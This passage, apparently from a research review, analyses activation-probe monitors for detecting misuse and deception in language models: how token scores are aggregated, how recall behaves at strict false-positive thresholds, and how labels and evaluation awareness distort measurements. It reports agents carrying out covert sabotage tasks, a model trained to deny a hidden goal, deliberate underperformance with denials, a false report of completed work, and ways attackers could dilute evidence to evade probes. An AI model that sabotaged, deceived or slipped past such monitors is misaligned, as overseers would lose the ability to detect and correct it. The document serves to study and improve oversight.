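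The line implies that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance. Then −log p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or to three-quarters of its value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have about a 2% chance of a harmful answer.

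Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000.

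Extrapolating from the top ten scores predicted risk more accurately than fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, which relies mostly on ordinary queries. The top-ten method was wrong by a factor of about 50 on average and underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while the normal distribution was wrong by a factor of about 250 and underestimated it 72% of the time. The gap was wider for predicting how often queries would pass a given level of risk, where the typical error was a factor of 6 or 7 for the top-ten method and at least 2,000 for the normal distribution.

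Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, as a warning of how close a model is to some undesired behaviour. This supports watching for the extremes of query risk. However, a query could have a high chance of producing harmful output with only moderate activation of every known feature. The forecasts would support monitoring extreme activations only if those activations tended to occur on the riskiest queries.

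The same study found that the chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no individual query was very risky. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99.3%. A monitor that flags only exceptionally risky queries would flag none of these.

The extrapolation can also fail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that it assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If these prompts have little in common with ordinary ones, no forecast based on the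 test can anticipate them.

They checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Angell and colleagues had better results with forecasts based on sampled answers, but they randomly divided rewordings of the same 309 requests between the test and the simulated deployment. Almost every kind of request in the deployment was therefore also in the test.

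### A worked case of each kind

As a first example, with invented numbers, suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day. In 1 million of them, a flattery feature is moderately active and raises the chance of undeserved praise by 2 percentage points. In another 10,000, it is extremely active and raises the chance by 50 points. The moderate activations cause 20,000 flattering answers a day and the extreme ones cause 5,000, so a monitor that blocked every extreme case would still miss 80% of the harm.

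Lowering the threshold would be a poor solution, because the monitor would have to block 50 answers with moderate activation to prevent one case of flattery. Measuring the average rate of flattery would work better. If 10% of answers would be flattering without the feature, the extra 25,000 raise the share to 10.25%. The developer could detect this rise by grading 500,000 random answers from the model with the feature's influence and 500,000 from a version without it, since the standard error on the difference would be about 0.06 percentage points. The developer could then retrain the model. This case favours a monitor that tracks average behaviour over all traffic.

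Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's servers runs a million sessions. In 100,000 of them, a feature for destructive intent is moderately active and adds a one-in-a-million chance that the agent deletes the backups. In 100 sessions the feature is extremely active and adds a one-in-20 chance. The expected number of deletions is 0.1 from the moderate sessions and 5 from the extreme ones, which therefore account for 98% of the expected harm. Five deletions would barely change an average taken over a million sessions. This case favours a monitor that acts on extreme readings, provided it pauses the agent before the command runs. An operator would have to review 100 sessions to prevent about five deletions.

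The second result depends heavily on the added chance of a deletion in each moderate session. If that chance were one in 10,000, the moderate sessions would cause 10 deletions, two-thirds of the total, and the threshold monitor would miss all of them. To prevent them by the same method, the operator would have to review 10,000 sessions for each deletion, compared with 20 in the extreme range.

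## Peak, average and windowed scores over a conversation

Whether a threshold monitor responds to moderate readings depends on its aggregation rule, which turns a conversation's many token scores into one. The argument against threshold monitors relies on the assumption that they act only on extreme readings. This is true when a monitor compares the highest token score with a strict threshold. But operators can also set a threshold on the average, and then a conversation can set off the alarm without containing any extreme tokens.

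### Rules for combining token scores

Let s₁ to sₙ be a probe's scores for the n tokens of a conversation, and x₁ to xₙ the activations behind them. These are the common rules:

| Rule | Score for the conversation |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum | The largest sⱼ |
| Exponential moving average | The largest eⱼ, where e₀ = 0 and eⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) eⱼ₋₁ |
| Softmax weighting | Σ aⱼ sⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) |
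| Attention weighting | Σ aⱼ (v·xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(q·xₖ) |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest average of m consecutive scores |

In the exponential moving average, α sets how quickly old scores fade. Kramár and colleagues use 0.5, which gives the last four tokens 94% of the weight, so the result is close to a maximum.

Softmax weighting gives higher scores more weight, and the temperature τ controls how much more. Suppose 99 tokens score 0 and one scores 6. The mean is 0.06 and the maximum is 6. Softmax weighting gives 4.8 at τ = 1 and 0.19 at τ = 5, so the same formula can behave much like the maximum or the mean.

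Attention weighting uses two learned directions. The direction v gives each token's score, and q determines how much that score counts. A token can therefore get a large weight even if its score is low.

### An example with 100 tokens

Suppose every conversation has 100 tokens, and token scores in harmless conversations are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless conversations.

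The mean of 100 such scores has a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1, so the threshold for the mean is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.233. For the maximum, all 100 scores must stay below the threshold t in 99% of harmless conversations. That requires Φ(t)¹⁰⁰ = 0.99, which gives t = 3.72. One harmless token in 10,000 exceeds this level. The table also includes a windowed rule, which divides the conversation into ten blocks of ten tokens and takes the highest block average. Its threshold is 0.98.

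| How harmful conversations differ | Caught by the mean | Caught by the maximum | Caught by the highest block average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token scores 0.3 higher | 75% | 3% | 15% |
| One token scores 6 higher | 4% | 99% | 12% |
| One block of ten tokens scores 2 higher | 37% | 36% | 99.9% |

Raising every score by 0.3 moves the average to 0.3, which is 0.67 standard deviations above the threshold for the average, so the chance of passing it is Φ(0.67), or 75%. For the maximum, the same shift only raises each token's chance of passing the threshold from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. By contrast, raising one token's score by 6 adds only 0.06 to the average but takes that token far above the maximum's threshold of 3.72.

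The first row shows that a threshold monitor can act on moderate scores as well as extreme ones. The threshold for the mean is 0.233, and about 41% of individual harmless tokens score above that. The mean catches three-quarters of the harmful conversations of this kind, even though each has only about two tokens in the top 1% of harmless scores, compared with one in a harmless conversation.

A monitor can also apply both rules, allotting half of the allowed false alarms to each. It then catches about 67% of the conversations with a small shift on every token and 98% of those with one very high token. Using both rules this way reduces detection much less than choosing the wrong rule does.

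The block average does so well in the last row partly because the raised tokens fill exactly one block. If they were split evenly between two blocks, it would catch 78%. Rolling windows avoid this problem because one always covers the whole run, but there are more of them, so the threshold has to be a little higher.

### Correlated scores

Real token scores are not independent. A model's activations at each token depend on the text before it, and a topic can raise the scores of a whole conversation, as a harmless novel about a liar might. Suppose that any two token scores in a harmless conversation have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their mean is then

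√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

With 100 tokens and a correlation of only 0.1 between their scores, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.33 instead of 0.1. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold for the mean from 0.233 to 0.77. The monitor then catches 8% of the conversations in which every token scores 0.3 higher, down from 75%. Longer conversations barely help, because the standard deviation never falls below the square root of the correlation, or 0.32. The maximum still catches 99% of the conversations with one very high token, because a correlation this weak hardly changes how often harmless tokens reach its threshold of 3.72.

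Correlation weakens the mean less when it fades with distance. If the correlation between scores is 0.5 for neighbouring tokens and halves with each additional token of distance, then 100 tokens carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the mean catches 28%.

Averaging scores over a conversation reduces noise that varies from token to token, but it doesn't correct for a harmless topic that raises every score. A monitor can therefore benefit from many moderate readings only if its probe responds more to harmful intent than to the topic.

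### Google's comparison on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues compared aggregation rules for probes that detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, all short prompts except for 41 multi-turn attacks. The test included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which were mostly code with either an ordinary coding request or a harmful one placed in it.

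Each probe's threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted average of its error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The thresholds were set using only short prompts, so the long prompts tested whether a threshold still works when the length changes.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
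|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 88% | 0% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.7% | 14% |
| Sum of 20 maximums | 0% | 82% |
| Rolling windows | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

On short attacks, the same six probes all missed between 9% and 14%. The aggregation rule made little difference until the prompts became long.

Suppose an operator keeps the maximum-score threshold of 3.72 from the 100-token example and applies it to harmless conversations of 10,000 tokens. Each conversation then amounts to 100 checks at a 1% false-positive rate, so 63% of them set off the alarm. The mean has the opposite problem, because it can miss high scores on a small share of the tokens. Even if 100 of the 10,000 tokens each score 6 higher, the mean rises by only 0.06, far short of the threshold of 0.233.

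Attention weighting can have the same dilution problem. For 100 harmful tokens to receive half of the total weight in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each needs about 9,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, so q·x has to be about 9.1 higher for the harmful tokens. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a difference of 2.2 is enough.

The probe that flagged 82% of harmless prompts takes the maximum along each of 20 learned directions and adds the results. A version with fewer directions flagged only 8% of them and missed 0.4% of attacks, so a maximum can fail badly, but the 82% isn't evidence of how it usually performs.

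Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for their further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. This makes it less sensitive to an isolated high score than a plain maximum, and it prevents harmless text elsewhere in the prompt from diluting a harmful passage. Its lead over the older designs was statistically clear. But when the researchers resampled the results, it beat a design found by an automated search only 51% of the time, so windows are not the only good solution.

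The last row of the table shows that a weighted average over the whole prompt can also work if its training includes long prompts. The ordinary attention probe therefore failed partly because its training data lacked them. Including them made training cost 22 times as much, though, and the rolling-window probe got similar results from short examples alone.

### Conversations that turn harmful gradually

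Kramár and colleagues also tested attacks that begin with innocent or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious over several turns. The harmless conversations in this test covered security topics in a similar way but never turned malicious.

| Probe | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 63% | 8% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 5% | 75% |
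| Rolling windows | 26% | 11% |

The exponential moving average probably did badly on harmless conversations because almost any long discussion of hacking contains a few alarming words in a row. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. In an earlier version of the comparison, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which raised the thresholds. The exponential moving average still flagged 67% of the harmless conversations, while the mean missed 93% of the attacks. The rolling-window probe flagged only 2% of the harmless conversations but missed 39% of the attacks.

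These false-alarm rates are rough. They are all multiples of 1/61, so the test probably used only 61 harmless conversations, and a rate of 11% would mean seven false alarms. The task is also hard for larger monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to spot attacks in the text, missed 14% of them and flagged 20% of the harmless conversations.

Another approach is to measure how the model's activations change from one turn to the next. *NeuroFilter* (2026) does this for attacks in which every prompt looks harmless by itself. It subtracts the previous turn's activations from the current turn's and calls the difference activation velocity. A probe can then check for a steady drift towards a forbidden result, even if no single turn gets a high score.

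### Which rule suits which kind of evidence

The best rule in Google's test is not the best everywhere. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for about 8,000 artificial examples and tested them on six other datasets. Attention weighting, softmax weighting and the mean did best, with only small differences between them. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close on only one dataset, a set of medical dialogues.

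Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its text, while a maximum depends mainly on the most alarming word. The inputs were also at most about 4,000 tokens long, so harmless text could dilute the mean much less than in Google's long prompts.

Even the attention probe could score a prompt too high or too low. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". Its score could fall when they put a harmful request after a harmless one, such as asking for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

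Two other comparisons fit the idea that the rule should match where the evidence lies. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) concerns hallucinations, where a false answer may depend on one wrong name or date. Maximums beat means in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, though by an average of only 0.015 to 0.021 in AUROC. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the maximum worse than a last-token reading in all six of its comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUROC for truthfulness. For the sentiment of reviews, which is spread over the whole text, the mean did about as well as the last token. However, the probes in that comparison were trained only on last tokens, so the result shows that such a probe works badly when applied to every token. A probe trained for the maximum might have done better.

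Requests about weapons are hard for any rule that relies on a few high scores, because legitimate experts use the same vocabulary as attackers. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to make a probe depend on more of the text. They started from an Anthropic design that averages scores over a sliding window of the last 16 tokens and, during training, gives the highest-scoring windows most of the weight. Their version trains on the plain average of the eight highest-scoring windows. For harmless examples, it adds a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows vary widely, which discourages isolated peaks.

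At a 1% false-positive rate, recall improved by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes. Switching from the older weighting to the eight-window average seems to explain only part of this gain. On chemical weapons, the switch alone raised a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates from 78.9% to 81.0% for a Llama model, whose results varied by 2.8 points between training runs. For a Qwen model, the score rose from 73.5% to 75.5%, with much less variation.

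The eight highest-scoring windows are also not fully independent. Windows overlap, so one very high token appears in 16 of them and could account for all eight. He and colleagues acknowledge that long, legitimate technical discussions still cause false alarms, because they keep scores high over many windows. The researchers also expect that attackers could add harmless text to break up the evidence, or choose wording that keeps scores low and even.

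### Classifying the whole curve of scores

All of these rules reduce a conversation to one number and discard the order of the scores. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) kept the whole sequence, which they call a probe trajectory. They studied seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and tried to predict from the prompt and those steps whether the final answer would be harmful.

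Scores from single tokens were too erratic to follow, ranging from 0 to 1 and changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Chrabąszcz and colleagues therefore tracked the highest value so far of each number in the internal representation, and used the probe to compute a new score from these maximums at every token. The score could still fall, because a high value can count as evidence against harm. They then described each curve of scores by features such as its average, trend, variability and final level, and trained a second classifier on those features.

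Using the trajectory helped most where the original probe was weak. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In 34 of them, the original probe had an AUROC below 0.70, and using the trajectory raised it by 0.217 on average. Probes that were already accurate had little room to improve. With one Qwen model, for example, AUROC rose from 0.959 to 0.967.

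Some of the largest gains may be due partly to poor baselines. On one dataset, the original probe for a Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.307, which means it tended to score harmful answers lower than harmless ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.693. A trajectory classifier trained on examples from the same source reached 0.933, so the shape of the curve probably added useful information, but the difference from 0.307 overstates its contribution.

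The most informative features for harm described the end of the score curve, such as the final score and its ratio to the peak. A high peak followed by a fall could mean that the model processed a harmful request and then refused it. A monitor based on the maximum would treat this case the same as one where the score stayed high. For math errors, the most informative features described how much the curve fluctuated.

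Trajectories were less useful in the cases that worry safety researchers most, where the written reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, or the reverse. At a 5% false-positive rate, the original probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of these cases, with no significant difference between them. The classifier also didn't always transfer to new material. In mathematics, training it on one problem set and testing it on another lowered its AUROC by 0.187 in one direction and 0.033 in the other.

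A probe can also learn which information to keep from earlier tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes one that updates a running summary of 128 numbers at every token, so that each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one. The monitor flags a session if any token's score passes a threshold, but a high score can result from evidence built up over many tokens. Other probes' scores also reflect earlier text to some extent, because a model's activations depend on it.

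The memory improved detection of individual harmful passages more than detection of harmful sessions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports that, with thresholds set to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions in the validation data, the probe caught 80% of harmful sessions, compared with 76% for a similar probe without memory. For individual harmful passages, the figures were 65% and 50%.

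The choice of training labels involved a similar trade-off. In one comparison, the researchers trained one probe with a label for each passage and another with a single label for each session. They scored both on a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates up to 10%. The probe with session labels was slightly better at recognising harmful sessions (0.958 compared with 0.947), but much worse at picking out the harmful requests within them (0.641 compared with 0.900).

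If a monitor is supposed to stop harm, it matters where in the session its first alarm comes. The probe with memory raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful passage in 66% of the 2,828 harmful sessions, using the looser threshold set for 5% false alarms. In another 28%, the first alarm came in a later passage, so a count of detected sessions would include many in which the model might already have given harmful help.

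## What probes for deception and harmful intent miss at strict thresholds

When the threshold is set for 1% false positives, recent deception probes catch between a fifth and nine-tenths of the cases in their tests. Some probes are better than others, but the studies also differ in what they count as a case, a false alarm and a lie.

### Sabotage by AI agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS, a dataset they built from 163,016 transcripts. Each label records whether the assistant's last reply contains a statement the model believes to be false. The truth usually appears earlier in the transcript. In a typical example, the assistant gives a false answer, the user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the assistant says yes.

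The probes were tested on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs for AI agents. Half of the runs are honest. In the other half, the agent is also instructed to carry out a second task that the user did not ask for. For example, one agent that was repaying a user's friends after a holiday also scheduled a payment of 5,000 to another account, labeled "resort fees". The probe scores the run after every action. A judge model finds the first action that serves the second task. That action and all later ones count as harmful, and all other actions count as harmless.

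The highest AUROC was 0.987. This is the recall of the probe that did best at the 1% setting for each of three large models:

| Model acting as the agent | Recall at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 83% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 76% | 89% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 46% | 64% | 79% |

The choice of probe affects recall far more than it affects AUROC. On Qwen3.5-397B, the four probe designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, but at the 1% setting one design caught 22% of harmful steps and another caught 73%.

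### How a high AUROC can hide a low recall

AUROC is the average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average. A monitor that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol read agents' transcripts and rate each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. The tests came from BashArena, where agents do system administration and may also be instructed to leak passwords or disable a firewall. Between 4.6% and 11.9% of the harmless steps got the top score, including steps that triggered the provider's safety filter, which were counted as 100. Any threshold that flagged the top score flagged all of these steps, so the monitor could not operate at a 1% false-positive rate, even though its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96.

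Claude Haiku 5.5 did better as a text monitor, and its AUROC almost matched the probe's:

| Agent | Probe: AUROC | Probe: recall at 1% | Haiku: AUROC | Haiku: recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 73% | 0.976 | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 66% | 0.967 | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 92% | 0.967 | 48% |

For Qwen, the probe and Haiku differ by 0.004 in AUROC, but the probe has twice the recall. The probe's recall is close to what its AUROC would imply if the scores for the two classes followed normal curves of equal width (72%, 65% and 85%). Haiku's recall is well below the equivalent figures (68%, 61% and 61%), perhaps because it gives whole-number scores, so many steps share the same few values.

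### Steps, turns and whole runs

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* looks much worse than these. Its AUROC was 0.979, but its recall at the 1% setting was 18.9%, or 7 of 37 deceptive runs. With so few runs, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 34%. The probe caught 21 of the 37 at the 2% setting and all of them at 5%. Its task was also harder, because it read the activations of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed transcripts produced by Gemini, so it could not detect information in Gemini's activations that was missing from the transcripts.

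*AgentDecept* also measures recall per run but false positives per turn, and a run's score is its highest token score. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so if turns were independent, a 2% false positive rate per turn would flag 28% of honest runs.

The probe must have flagged fewer than 28% of honest runs, because if it had flagged that many while missing 43% of deceptive ones, its AUROC could not have been above 0.88. With an AUROC of 0.979, it could have flagged at most about 5% of honest runs at that setting, assuming the AUROC compares whole runs, as the listed counts of 37 and 295 suggest. The false alarms were therefore probably concentrated in a few runs.

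Hollinsworth and colleagues measure both the false positive rate and the detection rate per step. An honest SHADE-Arena run by Qwen has about 31 steps, so a 1% false positive rate per step would flag 27% of honest runs if steps were independent. A sabotage run has about 14 harmful steps, and a monitor needs to catch only one of them, preferably the first. Catching 73% of harmful steps could therefore mean catching nearly every sabotage run if the missed steps are scattered across runs, but if they are concentrated in a few runs, the monitor would miss some of those runs entirely.

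### Signals just below the threshold

A probe can miss a case because the signal is below the threshold, because aggregation dilutes the signal, or because there is no signal to detect. Lowering the threshold fixes only the first problem.

This seems to be the most common reason for misses in these tests. For Qwen, the best probe missed 27% of harmful steps at the 1% threshold, but about three-quarters of those scored above the 5% threshold. A step with no signal would have only about a 4% chance of scoring between the two thresholds, so chance explains little of this result. Chance may explain more in *AgentDecept*, where all 30 runs missed at the 1% threshold passed the 5% threshold. With 16 independent turns per run, about half of those runs would have passed by chance.

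Critics of threshold monitors have these moderate scores in mind, and a lower threshold does catch them. How many false alarms it adds for each extra catch depends on how rare sabotage is. If one run in 1,000 is a sabotage run and the rates for Qwen carry over, moving from the 1% to the 5% setting catches about three more steps of that run and adds about 1,260 false alarms, or about 440 for each extra step.

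### Signals that aggregation dilutes

Averaging over a long text can dilute a short harmful passage. Lowering the threshold would then flag harmless texts about as readily as harmful ones, so changing the probe's input is a better remedy.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that detecting harmful intent by reading only the token that closes the user's turn worked about as well as taking the maximum over the whole prompt. They think the model gathers information about harmfulness at that token.

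Hollinsworth and colleagues ask the agent a question after each step for a similar purpose, so that the probe reads the question and the filled-in answer instead of averaging over the whole run. The question's wording matters in long runs. On BashArena, asking about "a hidden side task" rather than about anything the user had not requested raised one probe's AUROC by up to 0.12.

### Cases with no signal to find

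Some misses would remain at any useful threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny having any such goal. Its behaviour towards free-tier users did not change. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but it flagged only 2% of the denials to free users, no more than chance. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona might in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was correct not to flag those denials, but an auditor who asked only as a free user would have cleared a model that deceives its business customers.

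A signal can also appear when the context changes. Another model gave wrong answers to maths questions in English and denied underperforming. The probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, but the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour.

A model that sincerely holds a harmful belief is harder to detect, because it isn't hiding anything. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compared two small models that were hostile to users who asked about losing weight. One simply produced the hostility, while the other had learned to justify it as protecting the user. The two behaved almost identically. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the first model 96% of the time and the second 21%, below the 33% for the original, harmless model.

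If a sincere model's scores have the same distribution as an honest model's, the probe's recall equals its false-positive rate at every threshold. An operator who accepted false alarms on 20% of harmless conversations would catch 20% of the harmful ones.

The experiment is limited because the probe's threshold was far from strict, flagging a third of a harmless model's prompts, and because in other layers the probe flagged the second model in 60 to 67% of cases. Another probe, applied after the models had written their responses, always flagged the first model and never the second. But the second model scored about 10, on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, so a monitor that flagged unusual scores in both directions might have caught it. Haralambiev also found signs that a second version of this model, built on Gemma, still represented the topic as relevant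 to safety. A probe for dangerous subject matter might therefore catch models that a deception probe misses.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its rule for when to misbehave is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The proof seems to establish less than this, because the guarantee applies to observers who have only the inputs, while a probe reads what the model computed with the key. A model that follows such a rule has to compute the result, which may then be plainly visible in its activations. Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows whether real justifications are anywhere near this complex.

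A signal can also be present in a form that a particular probe does not detect. Natarajan and colleagues found that different types of deception call for different probes, which suggests that this is common. To test for it, one can train a new probe on some of the missed cases and check whether it detects the rest. If it does, the old probe used the wrong direction.

### One feature or many

Harmful intent in a user's prompt seems easier to detect than deception by the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a dense linear probe, which gives a weight to every activation, on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on 3,850 prompts from other collections. Some of these hid a harmful request inside a type of jailbreak (text meant to get round safety training) that the probe had not seen. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming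 text in capital letters.

Probes based on a single sparse-autoencoder feature were much worse than the dense probe and could not fit even the training examples. After the researchers trained the autoencoder further on chats, the gap narrowed, and the best single feature came close to the dense probe in some tests. Combinations of about 20 features fitted the training prompts well but still did worse than the dense probe on new kinds of prompt.

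This is partly because an autoencoder's sum of features omits some of the information in the original activations. A dense probe given this sum instead of the original activations lost 0.04 to 0.05 AUROC on the new prompts.

A monitor that triggers only when one "harmful intent" feature reaches its extreme range is a poor threshold monitor. The dense probe's success suggests that much of the evidence is spread over many features, each of which may be only moderately active. But the comparison did not measure how strongly each feature fired on the prompts that single-feature probes missed, so it doesn't show directly that moderate activations explain the dense probe's advantage.

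### Doubtful labels

Researchers can measure recall only on cases they have labelled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently call deceptive or honest. They discuss several workarounds, which they consider valuable but insufficient.

*AgentDecept* labels a run by what the agent reported, regardless of its intent. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries, deleted no emails, and told the user that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The benchmark counts this as falsification because the execution record contradicts the claim. But if the agent had lost track of what it had done, the claim was an honest mistake, so a perfect lie detector would not flag it and the benchmark would record a miss.

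Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these doubts by targeting knowing falsehoods, but their definition excludes true statements that mislead. Among the deceptive runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash that *AgentDecept* could classify, 20% involved concealing something rather than stating a falsehood.

Adding a probe for each kind of deception can make detection worse. *AgentDecept* also reports a combined detector that fires when any of its probes for falsification, concealment or evasive wording passes its threshold. It caught 14 of 39 deceptive runs at the 2% setting, while the falsification probe alone caught 21 of 37. This is probably because the three probes shared one false-alarm allowance, so each needed a stricter threshold.

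Strict thresholds are also very sensitive to wrong labels. The SHADE-Arena test for Qwen has 16,896 steps labeled harmless, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows 169 false alarms. About 5,900 of these steps come from sabotage runs, before the point where the judge marked the hidden task as starting. Suppose the agent had already started the hidden task in 3% of them, and the probe gave those steps its highest scores. These 176 steps would exceed the allowance. The threshold would have to rise, and the probe's measured recall would fall because those steps were mislabeled.

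An audit by Hollinsworth and colleagues suggests that such errors are possible. The judge is normally given one step at a time. When it was also given the agent's reasoning, it assigned the same label on an estimated 97.3% of steps, compared with 98.6% when it repeated the original task. In a representative sample, when the judge used the reasoning to settle a step it had left undecided, it usually labeled the step harmful. Undecided steps count as harmless, so each change to harmful moved a step into the other class. A stronger model with the full transcript assessed 40 of the disputed steps. It agreed with the original label on 9 and with the label based on the agent's reasoning on 22.

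A monitor can also label prompts correctly by detecting something unrelated to harm. In an early version of their data, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that one of the best features for detecting harmful prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions and the harmful prompts were all instructions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, but the problem would have been harder to see with a dense probe alone.

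### Training on a handful of harmful examples

For the most serious kinds of deception, developers may have only a few confirmed examples but an almost unlimited supply of ordinary conversations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten positive examples and compared using equally few negative examples with using hundreds or thousands.

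Using many negatives usually helped. For spam emails, it raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9.3 percentage points on average across the five best probes. For dishonest answers given under pressure, the gain was 3.4 points. But the extra negatives lowered the spam probes' recall by 3.1 points on text messages instead of emails.

They also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the positive examples this way raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling them with real spam. Multiplying the positive examples by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the model that wrote the spam.

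These results do not fully support the claim in the paper's title. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a modern model and that success with it does not guarantee success with complex misalignment. Ten examples of one kind of deception are also weak evidence of how the probe will do on another kind.

Harmless data also helps set the threshold. With 300 harmless examples, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the three highest scores, so one odd conversation can shift it substantially. With 30,000 examples, it depends on the 300 highest scores, so one conversation has much less effect.

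### Thresholds set on recognisable tests

Even good labels and plenty of data may not help if a model behaves differently in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, says some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

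Awareness of being tested is a particular problem for thresholds. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 36%. cheema notes that these percentages don't show how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

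If a model recognises that it is being tested, the monitor's threshold could be set too high or too low. Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful transcripts follow two equally wide normal curves three standard deviations apart, which gives 75% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose also that recognising a test raises the scores of harmless test transcripts by half a standard deviation, perhaps because many tests are about deception. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on those transcripts will be too high for real traffic, where the false-positive rate will be only 0.2% and recall will drop to 57%. If recognition instead lowers the scores by the same amount, recall will rise to 88%, but the false-positive rate will be 3.4%.

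Operators can avoid this error by setting the threshold on real traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. They can't measure recall in the same way, because that requires known cases of deception, and nearly all of those come from tests. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the agents in the sabotage runs were instructed to pursue a hidden task. A model that deceived without such instructions might produce a weaker or different signal.

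## Sending uncertain scores to a second check

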